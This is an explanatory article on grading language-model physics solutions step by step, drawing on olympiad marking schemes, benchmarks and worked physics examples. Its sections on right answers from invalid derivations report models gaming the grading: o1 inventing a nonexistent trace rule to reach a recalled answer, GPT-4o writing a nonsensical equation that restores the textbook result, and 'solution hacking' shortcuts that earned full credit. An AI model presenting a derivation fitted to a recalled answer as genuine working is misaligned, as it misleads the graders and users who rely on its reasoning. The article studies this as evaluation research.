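# Expert step-level grading of language-model solutions to physics problems

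## What does it mean to grade a physics solution step by step?

Physics olympiad and university exam problems require a derivation. The solver picks the laws that apply, writes them down for the given situation and works through the algebra to a formula or a number. Large language models, the text-generating programs behind systems such as ChatGPT, can write such derivations. Researchers measure how well they do this with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of problems with reference answers. Most benchmarks record only whether the last stated result matches the reference. The share of problems where it does is the model's final-answer accuracy. *HIPHO* (Yu, Wan and colleagues, 2025) compared twelve earlier benchmarks that included physics problems, and ten scored only the answer.

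Step-level grading means marking each step of a derivation separately, not just the final result. Researchers who grade language models this way take most of their rules from school and olympiad examiners, who have had to decide how to mark difficult cases for human candidates.

### Marks for working

SQA's *Physics* (2022), the Scottish Qualifications Authority's guidance for markers, gives a very simple example. A resistor carries a current of 1.5 A with 7.5 V across it, and the candidate has to find its resistance, for three marks. One mark is for a suitable relationship ($V = IR$), one for substituting the right numbers, and one for the answer with its unit, 5.0 Ω. A candidate who does everything right except the division, and writes 4.0 Ω, gets two marks. A candidate who writes 1.55 in place of 1.5 but still gives 5.0 Ω gets only the mark for the relationship, because a wrong substitution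 rules out the mark for the answer. If only the final answer were graded, the first candidate would get no marks and the second would get all three.

A marking scheme is the official list of creditable steps and the points each one earns. A rubric is any written set of grading criteria. Olympiad marking schemes award points for very small steps. In *Solution / marking scheme* (2023), for an International Physics Olympiad problem about particles in soil, the formula $v_0 = I_0/M$ for a particle's initial speed earns 0.4 points, and a contestant who gets only as far as $Mv_0 = I_0$ earns 0.2. EuPhO's *Theoretical Solutions* (2024), from the European Physics Olympiad, has a sixteen-line scheme for one 8-point question about a puck sliding along a curved wall. Realising that the puck slides at first earns 0.3 points, an expression for its speed earns 1 point, and each calculation error loses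 0.2 points. Partial credit means points for correct steps in a solution that is incomplete or ends wrongly.

### Errors carried forward

Suppose a contestant gets a wrong number in part (a) and then uses it correctly in part (b). Most examiners carry the error forward, which means they award the marks for the later steps even though those steps use the wrong value. *Marking*, an undated sheet of general rules for olympiad markers, gives the usual form of this rule. The contestant loses points for the wrong number but not for answers that follow coherently from it, unless the number is wrong by orders of magnitude.

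The exceptions vary between marking schemes. Under the general scheme of the International Olympiad on Astronomy and Astrophysics, IOAA (2023), a student loses no marks for an inherited error if the new result is physically reasonable, but loses 20% of the part's marks if they should have noticed that it was not. In the puck problem, EuPhO does not protect the student when the inherited expression has the wrong dimensions or involves wrong physics, such as leaving out friction. SQA is stricter within a single calculation, where the candidate who substitutes 1.55 and correctly works out 4.8 Ω gets only one mark of three.

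Rules like these leave room for judgement, and graders can give the same solution very different marks. *Using Large Language Models in Physics Education* (2026) describes a handwritten electromagnetism solution with a wrong substitution. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash treated the substitution as a minor numerical error, carried it forward and gave 4 marks out of 5. The human marker gave 1, reasoning that the error invalidated both the field strength and the acceleration calculated from it.

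### Two ways to choose what to grade

Before anyone can grade the steps of a solution, somebody has to decide what the steps are. They can come from a list that exists before the solution does. The grader goes down the list and decides, for each criterion $k$ worth $w_k$ points, what fraction $c_k$ of the credit the solution deserves (from 0 to 1):

$$S = \sum_k w_k\, c_k$$

Dividing $S$ by the total available, $\sum_k w_k$, gives a score between 0 and 1. Yu and colleagues grade models on olympiad papers against the official marking schemes where they exist. In *PhysAlign* (2026), human experts similarly grade short-answer and calculation questions, giving points for key conclusions and formulas.

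Or the grader can cut up the model's own derivation. If it has $n$ steps and step $j$ gets the grade $g_j$, the process score is the average:

$$P = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} g_j$$

*PHYSELITE* (Xu, Gao and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 11,586 olympiad-level problems, grades each step of a solution 1, 0.5 or 0. A step gets 1 if it is physically and mathematically correct. It gets 0.5 if it has the right idea but contains a local slip, omits a condition or is not fully carried out. It gets 0 if it is physically wrong, mathematically invalid or irrelevant.

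A list of criteria fixes the total in advance, so a solution loses points for a missing step. It also favours the method its writers had in mind. When an exam has several official marking schemes, Yu and colleagues grade against all of them and keep the highest score. A list can also include points for work that contestants weren't asked to do. In *Perfect score on IPhO 2025 theory by Gemini agent*, Huang (2026) graded an AI system's olympiad solutions by hand. The scheme for one 0.9-point sub-problem reserves 0.2 points for two limiting cases that the question didn't ask for, and Huang did not penalise solutions that left them out. A false statement that no criterion covers may lose no points.

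Physics problems often have several valid solutions, so Xu and colleagues grade the model's own steps instead of comparing them with an expected solution. But the number of steps in the denominator then depends on how the grader divides the solution. A correct but unfinished derivation could also score well, unless the grader marks a step down for being incomplete.

Both of these benchmarks use an LLM judge, a language model prompted to grade another model's solution. A simple program can compare a number with a reference value, but it cannot check an unfamiliar derivation, and people who can are slow and expensive. Huang graded only five solutions to each of three problems and still notes how laborious it was. Xu and colleagues ran eighteen models on every problem in both Chinese and English, for a total of more than 400,000 solutions. Human experts graded 800 of them to check the judges.

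### A worked example: the thickness of a film

In Problem 4716 of Xu and colleagues' benchmark, the solver has to find the thickness $d$ of a transparent film on a thick glass plate. The film's refractive index $n$ is about 1.3. The solver gets a graph of how much light passes through at each frequency when the light arrives head-on.

Some of the light goes straight through the film, and some bounces back and forth inside it once before leaving. The two waves reinforce each other at evenly spaced frequencies, so the graph has ripples, and the spacing of the ripples depends on the thickness. With $c$ for the speed of light and $m$ for a whole number that counts the maxima, the model's solution puts the maxima at the frequencies $\nu_m = mc/(2nd)$. Neighbouring maxima are then $\Delta\nu = c/(2nd)$ apart, and turning that round gives the thickness:

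$$d = \frac{c}{2n\,\Delta\nu}$$

What remains is to count ripples. The reference solution has about 34 maxima over 80 THz, so the spacing $\Delta\nu$ is about 2.35 THz and the film is about 50 μm thick. The model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, estimated six or seven ripples in 60 THz, took the spacing as 10 THz and arrived at 11.5 μm. These are the step grades, which come from OpenAI's GPT-5.2 acting as judge and not from a physicist:

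| Step | What the model did | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Identified thin-film interference and the maxima | 1 |
| 2 | Derived the frequencies of the maxima | 1 |
| 3 | Derived their spacing | 1 |
| 4 | Read the spacing off the graph, far too large | 0 |
| 5 | Calculated the thickness from that spacing | 0.5 |

Final-answer grading gives this solution a zero, the same score as a solution that showed no knowledge of interference. The process score is $(1+1+1+0+0.5)/5 = 0.70$, and the step grades show that the error is in reading the graph. A marking scheme would give a third score. Suppose it allotted 2 points for the condition on the maxima, 2 for the formula for $d$, 4 for the spacing and 2 for the thickness. The solution would then earn 6 points out of 10 with the error carried forward, and 4 without.

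The mean of 0.70 depends on how the judge divides the solution into steps and how it treats earlier errors. If the judge had counted the first three steps as one, the mean would be 0.50. If it had given full credit for correct work based on the earlier error, step 5 would get 1 and the mean would be 0.80. Such work doesn't always get half credit, either. In problem 4337, on a gas cycle, another model got a coefficient wrong, then correctly integrated the resulting expression, and received 0 for the integration.

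Step 2 also gives the wrong frequencies for the maxima in the transmitted light. Ordinary glass has a refractive index of about 1.5, higher than the film's, so light that reflects off the glass inside the film undergoes a half-wave shift. This puts the maxima halfway between the frequencies that the formula predicts. Xu and colleagues call the derivation correct, and it is correct for the spacing between maxima, because the shift moves every maximum by the same amount. If the model had counted the ripples properly, it would have reported the right thickness despite the wrong formula in step 2.

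### Right answers on invalid derivations

An answer can be right or wrong, and the derivation behind it can be valid or invalid, which makes four cases:

| | Derivation valid | Derivation invalid |
|---|---|---|
| **Final answer right** | Sound solution | Flawed correct answer |
| **Final answer wrong** | Slip outside the derivation, such as a miscopied result | Ordinary wrong solution, such as the one to problem 4716 |

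Final-answer grading distinguishes the rows of this table (whether the final answer is correct) but not the columns (whether the reasoning is correct). In the bottom row, it gives no credit for correct reasoning that ends in a wrong answer. *Large Scale AI Grading of Handwritten Physics Assessments* (2026) includes an olympiad script in which the contestant derived the correct expression but dropped a factor when copying it into the summary box. The script officially received full credit, but a check of the box alone would have given it zero.

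The opposite error occurs in the top row, where a flawed correct answer counts as a success. A flawed correct answer is a solution whose final answer is right but which relies on at least one invalid step, that is, one that is physically or mathematically wrong. The accuracy figure doesn't show how many of the successes are of this kind. Olympiad examiners try not to accept such solutions. Under the rules in *Marking*, a correct answer sheet with completely wrong working gets no points, and IOAA likewise gives none for a correct answer from an incorrect physical concept.

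Step-level grading does not always expose right answers reached by wrong reasoning. Yu and colleagues give each problem the larger of its answer score and its step score, so a right answer gets full marks whatever its derivation. Huang objects that this inflates scores if models reach correct answers by incorrect reasoning. Yu and colleagues defend the rule as the convention of human graders, which is only partly true. EuPhO's notes on a relativity problem allow full marks for a correct answer with no justification, but the rules in the last paragraph treat an answer with wrong justification differently.

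Average process scores can also hide flawed derivations behind correct answers. Two models could each get five out of ten problems right. The first has perfect derivations for its five correct answers and averages 0.5 on the other five problems. The second has one invalid step in five on every problem it gets right, so it averages 0.8 on those and 0.7 on the rest. Both have a final-answer accuracy of 50% and a process score of 0.75, but all of the second model's correct answers come from flawed derivations, while none of the first's do. *PhysAlign* explicitly warns that its score is mean credit, not the fraction of entirely correct solutions.

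To count correct answers with flawed solutions, a grader has to check the solution behind each correct answer and distinguish invalid steps from skipped ones. Examiners generally tolerate skipped steps. SQA gives all three marks for a bare "5.0 Ω", because the right answer implies the right relationship and substitution, while IOAA takes off half the marks for a correct answer without detailed calculation. Huang did not penalise a missing step if an expert could easily fill it in. The more generous rules depend on the assumption that a candidate could hardly have got the answer without doing the work, which is safer for a student in an exam hall than for a language model whose training data may have included the problem.

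A step can lose credit without containing an error. In problem 5801 of Xu and colleagues' benchmark, two identical balls at temperatures $T_0$ and $2T_0$ come into thermal contact, and a model correctly found the total change in entropy, $mc\ln(9/8)$, where $m$ is the mass of each ball and $c$ its specific heat. GPT-5.2 graded one step 0.5 because the model had used the standard formula without explaining the reversible path behind it. The human expert gave the same step 1 because the formula depends only on the initial and final states. If every step graded below 1 counted as invalid, GPT-5.2's grade would class this solution as a correct answer with flawed reasoning, even though nothing in it is false.

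## Which physics errors can leave the final answer right?

An invalid step usually makes everything after it wrong, including the final answer. But the answer can still be right if a later error cancels the first, or if the question asks for something the error doesn't affect. The solver may also have had the answer before starting the derivation.

### Two errors that cancel

Here is a constructed question about the film on glass in problem 4716, with thickness $d$ and refractive index $n$. At which wavelengths does it reflect the most light? Some light reflects off the top of the film and some off the glass underneath, and the second wave travels an extra distance $2d$ through the film. A solver who has never heard of phase shifts puts the maxima where the extra path is a whole number $m$ of wavelengths:

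$$2nd = m\lambda$$

The answer is correct even though the solver left out the half-wave shifts, because the two shifts cancel. Both reflected waves shift here, since the film has a higher index than air and the glass has a higher index than the film. If the film had a higher index than the glass, only the top reflection would shift, and the same formula would give the wavelengths the film reflects least.

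*Theoretical Physics Benchmark (TPBench)* (2025) warns that its automatic grading could pass a solution containing "self-annihilating mistakes". The grading program checks each answer by running the model's formula and the expert's on the same inputs. Theoretical physicists wrote the benchmark's 57 problems, which range from undergraduate to research level, and tried them on models from 2024 and early 2025.

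They also quote a suspicious line from OpenAI's GPT-4o, about a wave entering a conductor. The wave number $k$ should have an imaginary part, which describes how quickly the wave dies out. In a good conductor $k=\sqrt{i\omega\sigma}$, in suitable units, where $\omega$ is the wave's angular frequency and $\sigma$ the conductivity. GPT-4o had $\sqrt{\omega\sigma}$, which is real, so its wave would never die out. It then wrote:

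$$\sqrt{\omega\sigma} \approx \sqrt{\omega\sigma}\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt2}+\frac{i}{\sqrt2}\right)$$

This makes no sense as arithmetic, but the right-hand side is the textbook result, because the bracket equals $\sqrt{i}$. Elsewhere the physicists quote a wave equation, written in the same symbols, from which GPT-4o dropped a factor of $i$. They don't say whether both lines come from the same solution. If both lines do, the model dropped the $i$ in one and restored it in the other.

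### A derivation fitted to a known answer

A solver needs luck for their errors to cancel, but less of it if they already know the answer, because they can keep changing the derivation until it gives that answer.

OpenAI's o1 did something like this on a particle-physics problem in the same benchmark. The problem required the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of a product of matrices that included the factor $(1+\gamma_5)(1-\gamma_5)$. The square of the matrix $\gamma_5$ is 1, so this factor is zero and so is the whole trace. o1 wrote that one should avoid a vanishing trace by keeping the two brackets separate and expanding them later, but no such rule exists. According to *Theoretical Physics Benchmark (TPBench)*, o1 was working from expressions that were already wrong, and it invented the rule to reach a correct solution that it had guessed or recalled. It managed this in only one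 of several attempts.

A solution that gives the same trace as zero in one line and non-zero in the next is flawed, even if its final answer is correct. The scoring rules of *PHYRD* (2026), a benchmark based on theoretical physics research, allow an intermediate error if the solver explicitly corrects it, but not an unresolved contradiction like this one in a required argument.

Other recalled answers come with very little derivation at all. Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, describe a question about the shape of a hanging elastic rope whose natural length is zero. The derivation is short. Let $u$ be the fraction of the rope's mass that lies to the left of a given point. The tension in such a rope is proportional to how far it has stretched, so its horizontal and vertical components are $k\,dx/du$ and $k\,dy/du$ for some constant $k$. Only the vertical component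 has to change along the rope, to support the rope's mass $M$:

$$k\frac{d^2x}{du^2}=0, \qquad k\frac{d^2y}{du^2}=Mg$$

So $x$ is linear in $u$, $y$ is quadratic, and the rope hangs in a parabola. The model got stuck on the tension and wrote "let's recall known fact". It then stated that the shape is a parabola, added a two-line justification and got full credit. The paper doesn't say whether a physicist or an automatic judge selected this solution.

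Ren and colleagues call this solution hacking, which means reaching the right answer by a shortcut that replaces the step the problem was meant to test. A shortcut need not contain an invalid step. The rope does hang in a parabola, and a thin justification isn't necessarily false. Among 109 correct answers that they had classed as hacked, a program that looks only for wrong steps found none in 14.7%. OpenAI's o3-mini also skipped the derivation for a differential equation related to rotating black holes, giving only the solution that one finds after a "(lengthy) calculation". A reader can't tell from the text whether the missing step would have been valid. *PHYRD* doesn't give full credit for a bare formula if the question also asks for the derivation.

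In physics, the usual shortcut is to guess a formula from memory, plausibility or dimensions and then check it. This accounts for 66% of the physics solutions that Ren and colleagues' automatic judges flagged, including those with wrong answers. The figure is rough, because an early version of the judge agreed with human experts on the type of shortcut in only 48% of the 67 solutions, across three sciences, that both had flagged.

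Most guessed formulas in physics are wrong, according to Ren and colleagues, so few earn credit. Recalled results tend to be right when the problem matches the published one. One supersymmetry problem in *TPBench* uses a different sign convention from most of the literature. All the advanced models recognised the theory and wrote down the usual result from memory, but failed the problem because the sign was wrong. The same answer would have earned full marks under the usual convention.

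Xu and colleagues give an example in which the final number doesn't follow from the working. Claude Opus 4.6 had to find a metal's work function, the energy needed to free an electron from it, by subtracting the electron's kinetic energy from the photon's. It took the radius of the electron's orbit as 18 m instead of 18 cm, which makes the kinetic energy about 6,400 eV. Subtracting that from the photon's energy of about 3.5 eV should have given about −6,400 eV, but the model reported 1.3 eV, a plausible size for a work function. The correct value is 2.90 eV, so the answer was marked wrong. If the model had reported 2.90 eV, the same working would have passed a check of the final answer.

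### Wrong physics that gives the right formula

A black hole's Schwarzschild radius is the radius from within which light cannot escape. Calculating it properly requires general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity. The following constructed solution uses school mechanics instead. It treats light as a particle of mass $m$ and speed $c$, and sets its kinetic energy equal to the energy it needs to escape from a mass $M$:

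$$\frac{1}{2}mc^2=\frac{GMm}{r} \quad\Rightarrow\quad r=\frac{2GM}{c^2}$$

For the Sun, $GM = 1.327\times10^{20}\ \text{m}^3/\text{s}^2$ and $c^2 = 8.99\times10^{16}\ \text{m}^2/\text{s}^2$, so $r$ is about 2.95 km. General relativity gives the same formula, so checking the final answer cannot reveal an error in the derivation.

Both sides of the first equation are wrong. Kinetic energy is $mv^2/2$ only at speeds far below $c$, and light has no mass. The right-hand side is Newton's expression for gravitational energy, which doesn't hold when gravity is this strong. The physical picture is also wrong, because a ball thrown upwards at less than escape speed still rises before it falls back. By this reasoning, light from just inside $r$ would travel some way beyond $r$ before returning, whereas in general relativity it never gets out.

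The correct answer is less of a coincidence than it seems. Any length made from only $G$, $M$ and $c$ must be $GM/c^2$ times a numerical factor, so a solver who uses these three quantities only has to get the factor right. Writing the particle's energy as $mc^2$, which looks more relativistic, would give $GM/c^2$, which is missing the factor of 2. The Newtonian factor works because, in general relativity, a body that falls from rest far away obeys $(dr/d\tau)^2 = 2GM/r$, where $\tau$ is the time on its own clock, and this has the same form as Newton's result. But the solver hasn't shown that, and would need general relativity to do so.

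The same reasoning fails for starlight that passes close to the Sun. Again treat light as a particle with speed $c$, now passing at a distance $b$. It barely bends, so the solver can add up the Sun's sideways pull along a straight line:

$$v_\perp=\int_{-\infty}^{\infty}\frac{GMb}{(b^2+c^2t^2)^{3/2}}\,dt=\frac{2GM}{bc}$$

Dividing by $c$ gives a deflection of $2GM/(c^2b)$ radians. For light that grazes the Sun, $b$ is about $6.96\times10^8$ m, and the deflection is about 0.875 arcseconds. Astronomers observe 1.75 arcseconds. The Newtonian calculation misses the half that comes from the curvature of space. A model that used Newtonian gravity in both problems would get one right and one wrong, although its physics would be equally bad in each.

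### Errors that the question doesn't reach

In another constructed example, a wire loop with an area of 0.02 m² lies in a magnetic field that falls steadily from 0.5 T to zero in 0.1 s. The magnetic flux through the loop falls by 0.01 Wb, so the induced voltage is 0.1 V. Its sign, which gives the direction of the current, comes from the minus sign in Faraday's law, $\mathcal{E}=-d\Phi/dt$. A solver who forgets the minus sign gets the current's direction wrong, but if the question asks only for the magnitude of the voltage, the final answer of 0.1 V is still correct.

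Squaring can also remove a sign error. In quantum physics, a probability is the squared magnitude of an amplitude, so an amplitude with the wrong overall sign gives the right probability. If only one of several terms has the wrong sign, the sum is usually wrong and so is its square. *TPBench* includes a sign error by o3-mini, which evaluated two integrals and got $-1/K^2$ instead of $1/K^2$ for the second. Whether such an error affects the final answer depends on how the solver uses the integral. Huang also found a sign error in the Gemini agent's olympiad drafts.

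Sign errors are the most common kind that can leave the final answer right, but there are others. In problem 4716, omitting the half-wave shift moved every maximum equally, so it did not affect the spacing. Xu and colleagues describe another error by Claude Opus 4.6, in a problem about a mirror that focuses light from one point, at a distance $s$ from it, onto another at a distance $s'$. The solver has to prove that the mirror's cross-section is an ellipse, then give its equation, centre and axes. The model wrongly put the centre on the surface of the mirror but gave the correct semi-axes, $(s+s')/2$ and $\sqrt{ss'}$. Its answer failed because the problem required the centre, but would have been right if the problem had required only the axes.

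### Approximations within the tolerance

Graders have to allow for rounding, so they accept numerical answers that are slightly off. Xu and colleagues tell their LLM judges to ignore the intermediate steps when checking the answer and to accept any number within 5% of the reference, unless the problem requires an exact integer or rational value. Ren and colleagues also allow 5%. A solution that uses a bad approximation can therefore be marked correct if its answer is still within 5% of the reference.

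The standard formula for the period of a pendulum of length $L$ is $T_0=2\pi\sqrt{L/g}$, and it holds for small swings. For a swing that reaches an angle $\theta$ (in radians) on either side, the period is longer:

$$T=T_0\left(1+\frac{\theta^2}{16}+\frac{11\,\theta^4}{3072}+\dots\right)$$

In a constructed problem, a pendulum 1 m long swings out to 40°, or 0.698 radians. The second term in the bracket is 0.0305 and the third is 0.0009, so the true period is about 3.1% longer than the small-angle formula gives. With $g=9.81\ \text{m/s}^2$, the formula gives 2.006 s and the correct period is 2.069 s. The small-angle answer is about 3% too low, so it passes. It would pass at any amplitude up to about 51°.

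Whether using the small-angle formula at 40° counts as an invalid step depends on what the solver wrote. Ren and colleagues treat an approximation as legitimate if the solver states and justifies it and the task permits it. A solver who writes that the formula is off by a few per cent at 40°, and that this is accurate enough, has made no mistake. A solver who doesn't notice that 40° isn't small gets the same number but has used the formula outside its domain.

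An unsupported guess can also fall within the tolerance. One problem in *Theoretical Physics Benchmark (TPBench)* asks for a cubic polynomial that approximates a difficult integral $I(b)$ to within 10%. The models expanded the integrand around a point where the series doesn't converge, then used the result far from that point. In some attempts o3-mini also asserted that $I(0)=\pi/2$, but it couldn't give a coherent proof when the physicists pressed it. The numerical value is 1.652, so $\pi/2$ (1.571) is wrong by 4.9%, which is closer than the experts' own approximation of 1.546. The guess didn't answer the question, which asked for a polynomial, but a grader using the usual 5% tolerance would have accepted it if the question had asked only for $I(0)$.

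Most olympiad-style problems don't ask for a number, so an approximation can't pass by being close enough. In Xu and colleagues' benchmark, about two thirds of the problems have a symbolic answer, which must be mathematically equivalent to the reference, and only one in eight has a numerical answer. *TPBench* checks formulas on several sets of inputs, which would also help catch the pendulum error if the inputs included a large amplitude. At 90°, the small-angle formula gives a period that is 15% too low. No choice of inputs would expose the error in the derivation of the Schwarzschild radius, because the resulting formula is right for every mass.

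### Why wrong answers don't show which errors survive

Researchers often study a model's errors by collecting its wrong answers and sorting them by cause. Xu and colleagues sorted 100 randomly chosen wrong answers by Claude Opus 4.6 into six types of error. The published percentages add up to 101%, and the paper doesn't say whether people or a model did the sorting. For each type, the last column of this table gives an invented example, not taken from their study, of how such an error could leave the final answer right.

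| Type of error | Share of wrong answers | How it could leave the answer right |
|---|---|---|
| Misreading the setup or the stated conditions | 31% | The solver misreads the mass of a pendulum, which doesn't affect its period |
| Choosing or applying a physical law wrongly | 25% | The Newtonian derivation of the Schwarzschild radius |
| Algebraic or symbolic error | 18% | A later slip restores a lost factor |
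| Incomplete derivation | 13% | It can't, if a required result is missing |
| Misreading the geometry | 8% | The ellipse has the wrong centre, but the question asks only for its axes |
| Numerical mistake | 6% | The result is still within 5% of the reference |

Xu and colleagues conclude that the model fails more often in setting up a problem than in the algebra that follows. *UGPhysics* (2025), a benchmark of undergraduate problems, provides similar evidence. Human annotators reviewed 100 wrong answers by OpenAI's o1-mini and mostly found flawed reasoning, missing knowledge and misapplied knowledge, whereas calculation is a major source of errors in mathematics.

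These findings come from wrong answers and don't carry over to correct answers with flawed reasoning. Suppose a model misapplies a physical law in 100 solutions, 40 of which still reach the right answer, and makes an algebraic error in another 60, all of which end in a wrong answer. A researcher who collects only the wrong answers will find 60 with each type of error and conclude that the two types matter equally, even though all 40 flawed correct answers come from misapplied laws.

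More generally, let $N_k$ be the number of solutions with an error of type $k$, and let $s_k$ be the fraction of them that still reach the right answer. If each solution has only one error, then:

$$\text{wrong answers of type } k = N_k(1-s_k), \qquad \text{flawed correct answers of type } k = N_k s_k$$

A sample of wrong answers can't distinguish a rare error that always makes the final answer wrong from a common one that usually doesn't. An error that never makes the final answer wrong won't appear in the sample.

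Such a sample may also include correct answers. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) re-examines answers that benchmarks had marked wrong, and it separates the model's own errors from grading errors and from defects in the problem or its reference solution. In a grading error, the grader rejects a correct answer, typically because a rule-based program doesn't recognise an equivalent form.

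Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2025) collected some of the data needed to show which errors leave the final answer right. For *PhysReason*, they randomly sampled 1,000 model solutions and recorded by hand whether each answer was correct and where the first error occurred. They used these labels to test their automatic graders, but the labels could also identify solutions that contain an error and still reach the right answer. Their step-level scoring is also useful because it gives half the credit for a step's formula and half for the resulting value. A step with the wrong formula but the right value, like the one that gives the Schwarzschild radius, would score 0.5 and stand out.

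## How have physicists marked model answers to olympiad papers?

Someone has to read the solutions to find out which errors models make, including errors that leave the final answer correct. Physicists have done much of this work with solutions to olympiad papers, which come with official marking schemes and students' scores on the same problems.

### Six problems from the German olympiad

In *Evaluating GPT- and Reasoning-based Large Language Models on Physics Olympiad Problems*, Tschisgale, Maus and colleagues (2025) compared two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1-preview, with participants in the German Physics Olympiad. GPT-4o starts writing its answer immediately, while o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model, first works through the problem in hidden text. The six mechanics problems were worth 48 points in total and needed hardly any pictures, which models had read badly in earlier studies.

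GPT-4o received each problem with four sets of instructions, ranging from none to a worked example, and o1-preview received each with one. Each combination of problem, model and instructions produced 20 solutions, for a total of 600. A physics graduate student marked all of them using the olympiad's own marking schemes. An experienced physics teacher independently marked 60, the two resolved their disagreements, and the student then revised the marks for the other 540 to be consistent with what they had agreed. Teachers and jury members had marked the participants' solutions using the same schemes.

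The problems came from different years and rounds, so the researchers had no set of students who had sat all six. Instead, they assembled artificial exams by drawing one solution to each problem at random and adding up the six marks. They did this 100,000 times for each model and for the participants. The participants had the lowest average. GPT-4o's average was higher than theirs by 0.87 to 1.25 pooled standard deviations (Cohen's $d$), depending on its instructions, and o1-preview's was higher by 2.28.

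These values probably exaggerate the models' lead over real students. Each artificial participant combines answers from six people, so good and bad answers tend to even out. A real student who is good at one mechanics problem is usually good at the next, so real students' totals would vary more, making $d$ smaller. Students in the later rounds also worked against the clock and may have skipped problems. The solutions to four of the six problems were public before the models' training cutoff.

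When each problem was compared separately, o1-preview scored significantly higher than the participants on five of the six, and GPT-4o did so on three, whatever instructions it was given. These comparisons don't depend on the artificial exams.

### What the German markers took points off for

One problem was about a helicopter on Mars. A rotor turning at frequency $f$ in air of density $\rho$ pushes down a mass of air per second proportional to $\rho f$ and gives it a speed proportional to $f$, so the upward force is proportional to $\rho f^2$. None of the 100 model solutions got full marks, though some students did. The models most often lost marks for the mass of air per second, because they tended to assume the formula for the force without deriving it. All 20 solutions by o1-preview got 9 points out of 10.

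GPT-4o also lost marks at the end. It usually calculated the gravitational acceleration $g$ on Mars correctly, as the problem instructed, but then didn't use it. Some solutions set the upward forces on Earth and Mars equal, and others assumed that the helicopter weighs the same on both planets. The frequency needed to hover is proportional to $\sqrt{g/\rho}$, so leaving out the weaker gravity makes it about 1.6 times too high. Tschisgale and colleagues saw the same pattern in a second problem, where GPT-4o treated each part separately and didn't carry its results forward.

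In the second problem, the solver has to find when a capsizing iceberg releases the most energy. None of the 100 solutions counted the energy of the displaced water, yet o1-preview reliably found the correct condition despite the wrong physics.

The algebra for a rectangular block shows how this can happen. Let the block have height $h$, width $w$ and mass $m$, and let a fraction $r$ of it (about 0.9) lie under water. When it tips onto its side, the ice and the water together release

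$$E=\frac{1-r}{2}\,mg\,(h-w)$$

A solver who counts only the ice gets $\left(\tfrac12-r\right)mg(h-w)$ instead. With $r=0.9$ the leading factor is $-0.4$ rather than $0.05$, so the energy has the wrong sign and eight times the correct magnitude. But $m$ is proportional to $hw$, so for a given height both expressions depend on the width only through $w(h-w)$. Setting the derivative to zero gives $w=h/2$ in both cases.

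The official schemes could also be harsher than final-answer grading, as on a problem about the double Doppler effect, the frequency shift of a sound that reflects off a moving object. Some of the lowest marks went to o1-preview solutions with the correct final result. These solutions used an approximate formula for low speeds without deriving it, so they got very little of the credit for the derivation. When the researchers asked where the formula came from, o1-preview produced a correct derivation that would have earned full marks, so the low marks, though fair to the written solutions, understated what the model could do.

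In a problem about rockets, o1-preview often stated the correct final formula without deriving it. Some of its solutions mentioned that the formula could be derived by integrating an equation of motion, but skipped the integration, which is the hard part. Neither model ever solved the first part of the problem, on how air molecules bounce off a cone-shaped tip. Tschisgale and colleagues attribute this to a poor grasp of the geometry.

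The researchers generated half of GPT-4o's solutions six weeks after the other half, using the same prompts, and on some problems the marks differed significantly between the two batches. They suspect that OpenAI had altered the model without announcing it.

### Physics Supernova and the gold medallists

The International Physics Olympiad (IPhO) has a theory exam of three problems, worth 10 points each, and a separate experimental exam. Qiu, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Physics Supernova*, tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro on the theory problems of July 2025. They ran the model alone and as part of an agent, a program in which a model plans its work and calls tools. Their agent has one tool that sends a figure to a separate vision model for measurement, and another that looks for errors in a draft answer. Both versions solved every problem five times, with these average scores:

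| | Problem 1 | Problem 2 | Problem 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro alone | 8.46 | 5.30 | 7.66 | 21.4 |
| Physics Supernova | 9.02 | 6.08 | 8.40 | 23.5 |
| Level reached by the top 10% of students | about 9.0 | about 5.0 | about 8.0 | |

On theory, the agent would have placed 14th among the 406 contestants, and the model alone 30th. The gold medallists' median theory score was 22.8, but medals are awarded for theory and experiment together, so some of them won gold partly because of their experimental scores. The 37 contestants with the best theory scores had a median of 23.0. The agent scored half a point above that, which is less than the standard deviation of 0.8 between its runs.

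The paper describes the graders only as human experts who "include previous Olympiad medalists". One of its lead authors, Jingzhe Shi, won a gold medal in 2021 and marked at the 2022 olympiad, but the paper doesn't say whether he marked these solutions. The graders used the official marking scheme.

Their marks show that the measuring tool helped in one part of Problem 1, where the contestant has to read three peaks off a graph, at 0.03, 0.15 and 0.26 MHz. Without the tool, Gemini typically read 0.05, 0.16 and 0.28 MHz. With it, four of five attempts were within 0.01 MHz on all three peaks, and the average score for that part rose from 2.06 to 2.46 out of 3.

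The tools helped less with the longest part of Problem 2, which is about Cox's timepiece, an eighteenth-century clock powered by changes in air pressure. The agent averaged 3.62 out of 6.7 points on this part, and the model alone averaged 3.04. The agent lost 6.5 points on the whole exam, almost half of them on this part.

### What two gold medallists wrote in the margins

For *ScienceArena*, Zhao, Shi and colleagues (2026) recruited two former physics olympiad gold medallists who had both placed in the world's top ten. The two jointly marked five models' answers to the same IPhO theory exam. Chemistry medallists did the same for the 2025 chemistry olympiad. The archive has 525 marks, 200 of them for physics, and each mark is for one model's answer to one part of a question. The medallists commented on 85 of the 200 physics marks.

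Gemini 2.5 Pro came first with 24.1 points out of 30, ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5 with 21.8 and GLM 4.5, a Chinese model, with 21.2. Alibaba's Qwen3 235B got 15.2.

The physics comments that Zhao and colleagues discuss are about GPT-5. The medallists called its derivations on several early parts essentially perfect, but it lost points where it had to connect the algebra to something else in the problem. In Problem 1, it had to find the mass at the centre of a galaxy from a curve of orbital speeds. Its theory was correct, but it read the curve at the wrong point and got 0.3 out of 0.5 points. Huang later found that the curve is faulty, so even some accurate readings give a mass outside the official tolerance. GPT-5 also misread the three peaks that Gemini had trouble with, and got 0.3 out of 0.6 points for that part.

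GPT-5 did worst on Cox's timepiece. It wrote detailed equations for the first two parts but got zero out of one for each. According to the medallists, it had missed that the total force in the system is conserved and hadn't worked through the separate cases that the problem requires. Its later steps followed from one another but described a different physical situation from the one in the problem, so a grader who checked only whether each line followed from the previous one would have found little wrong.

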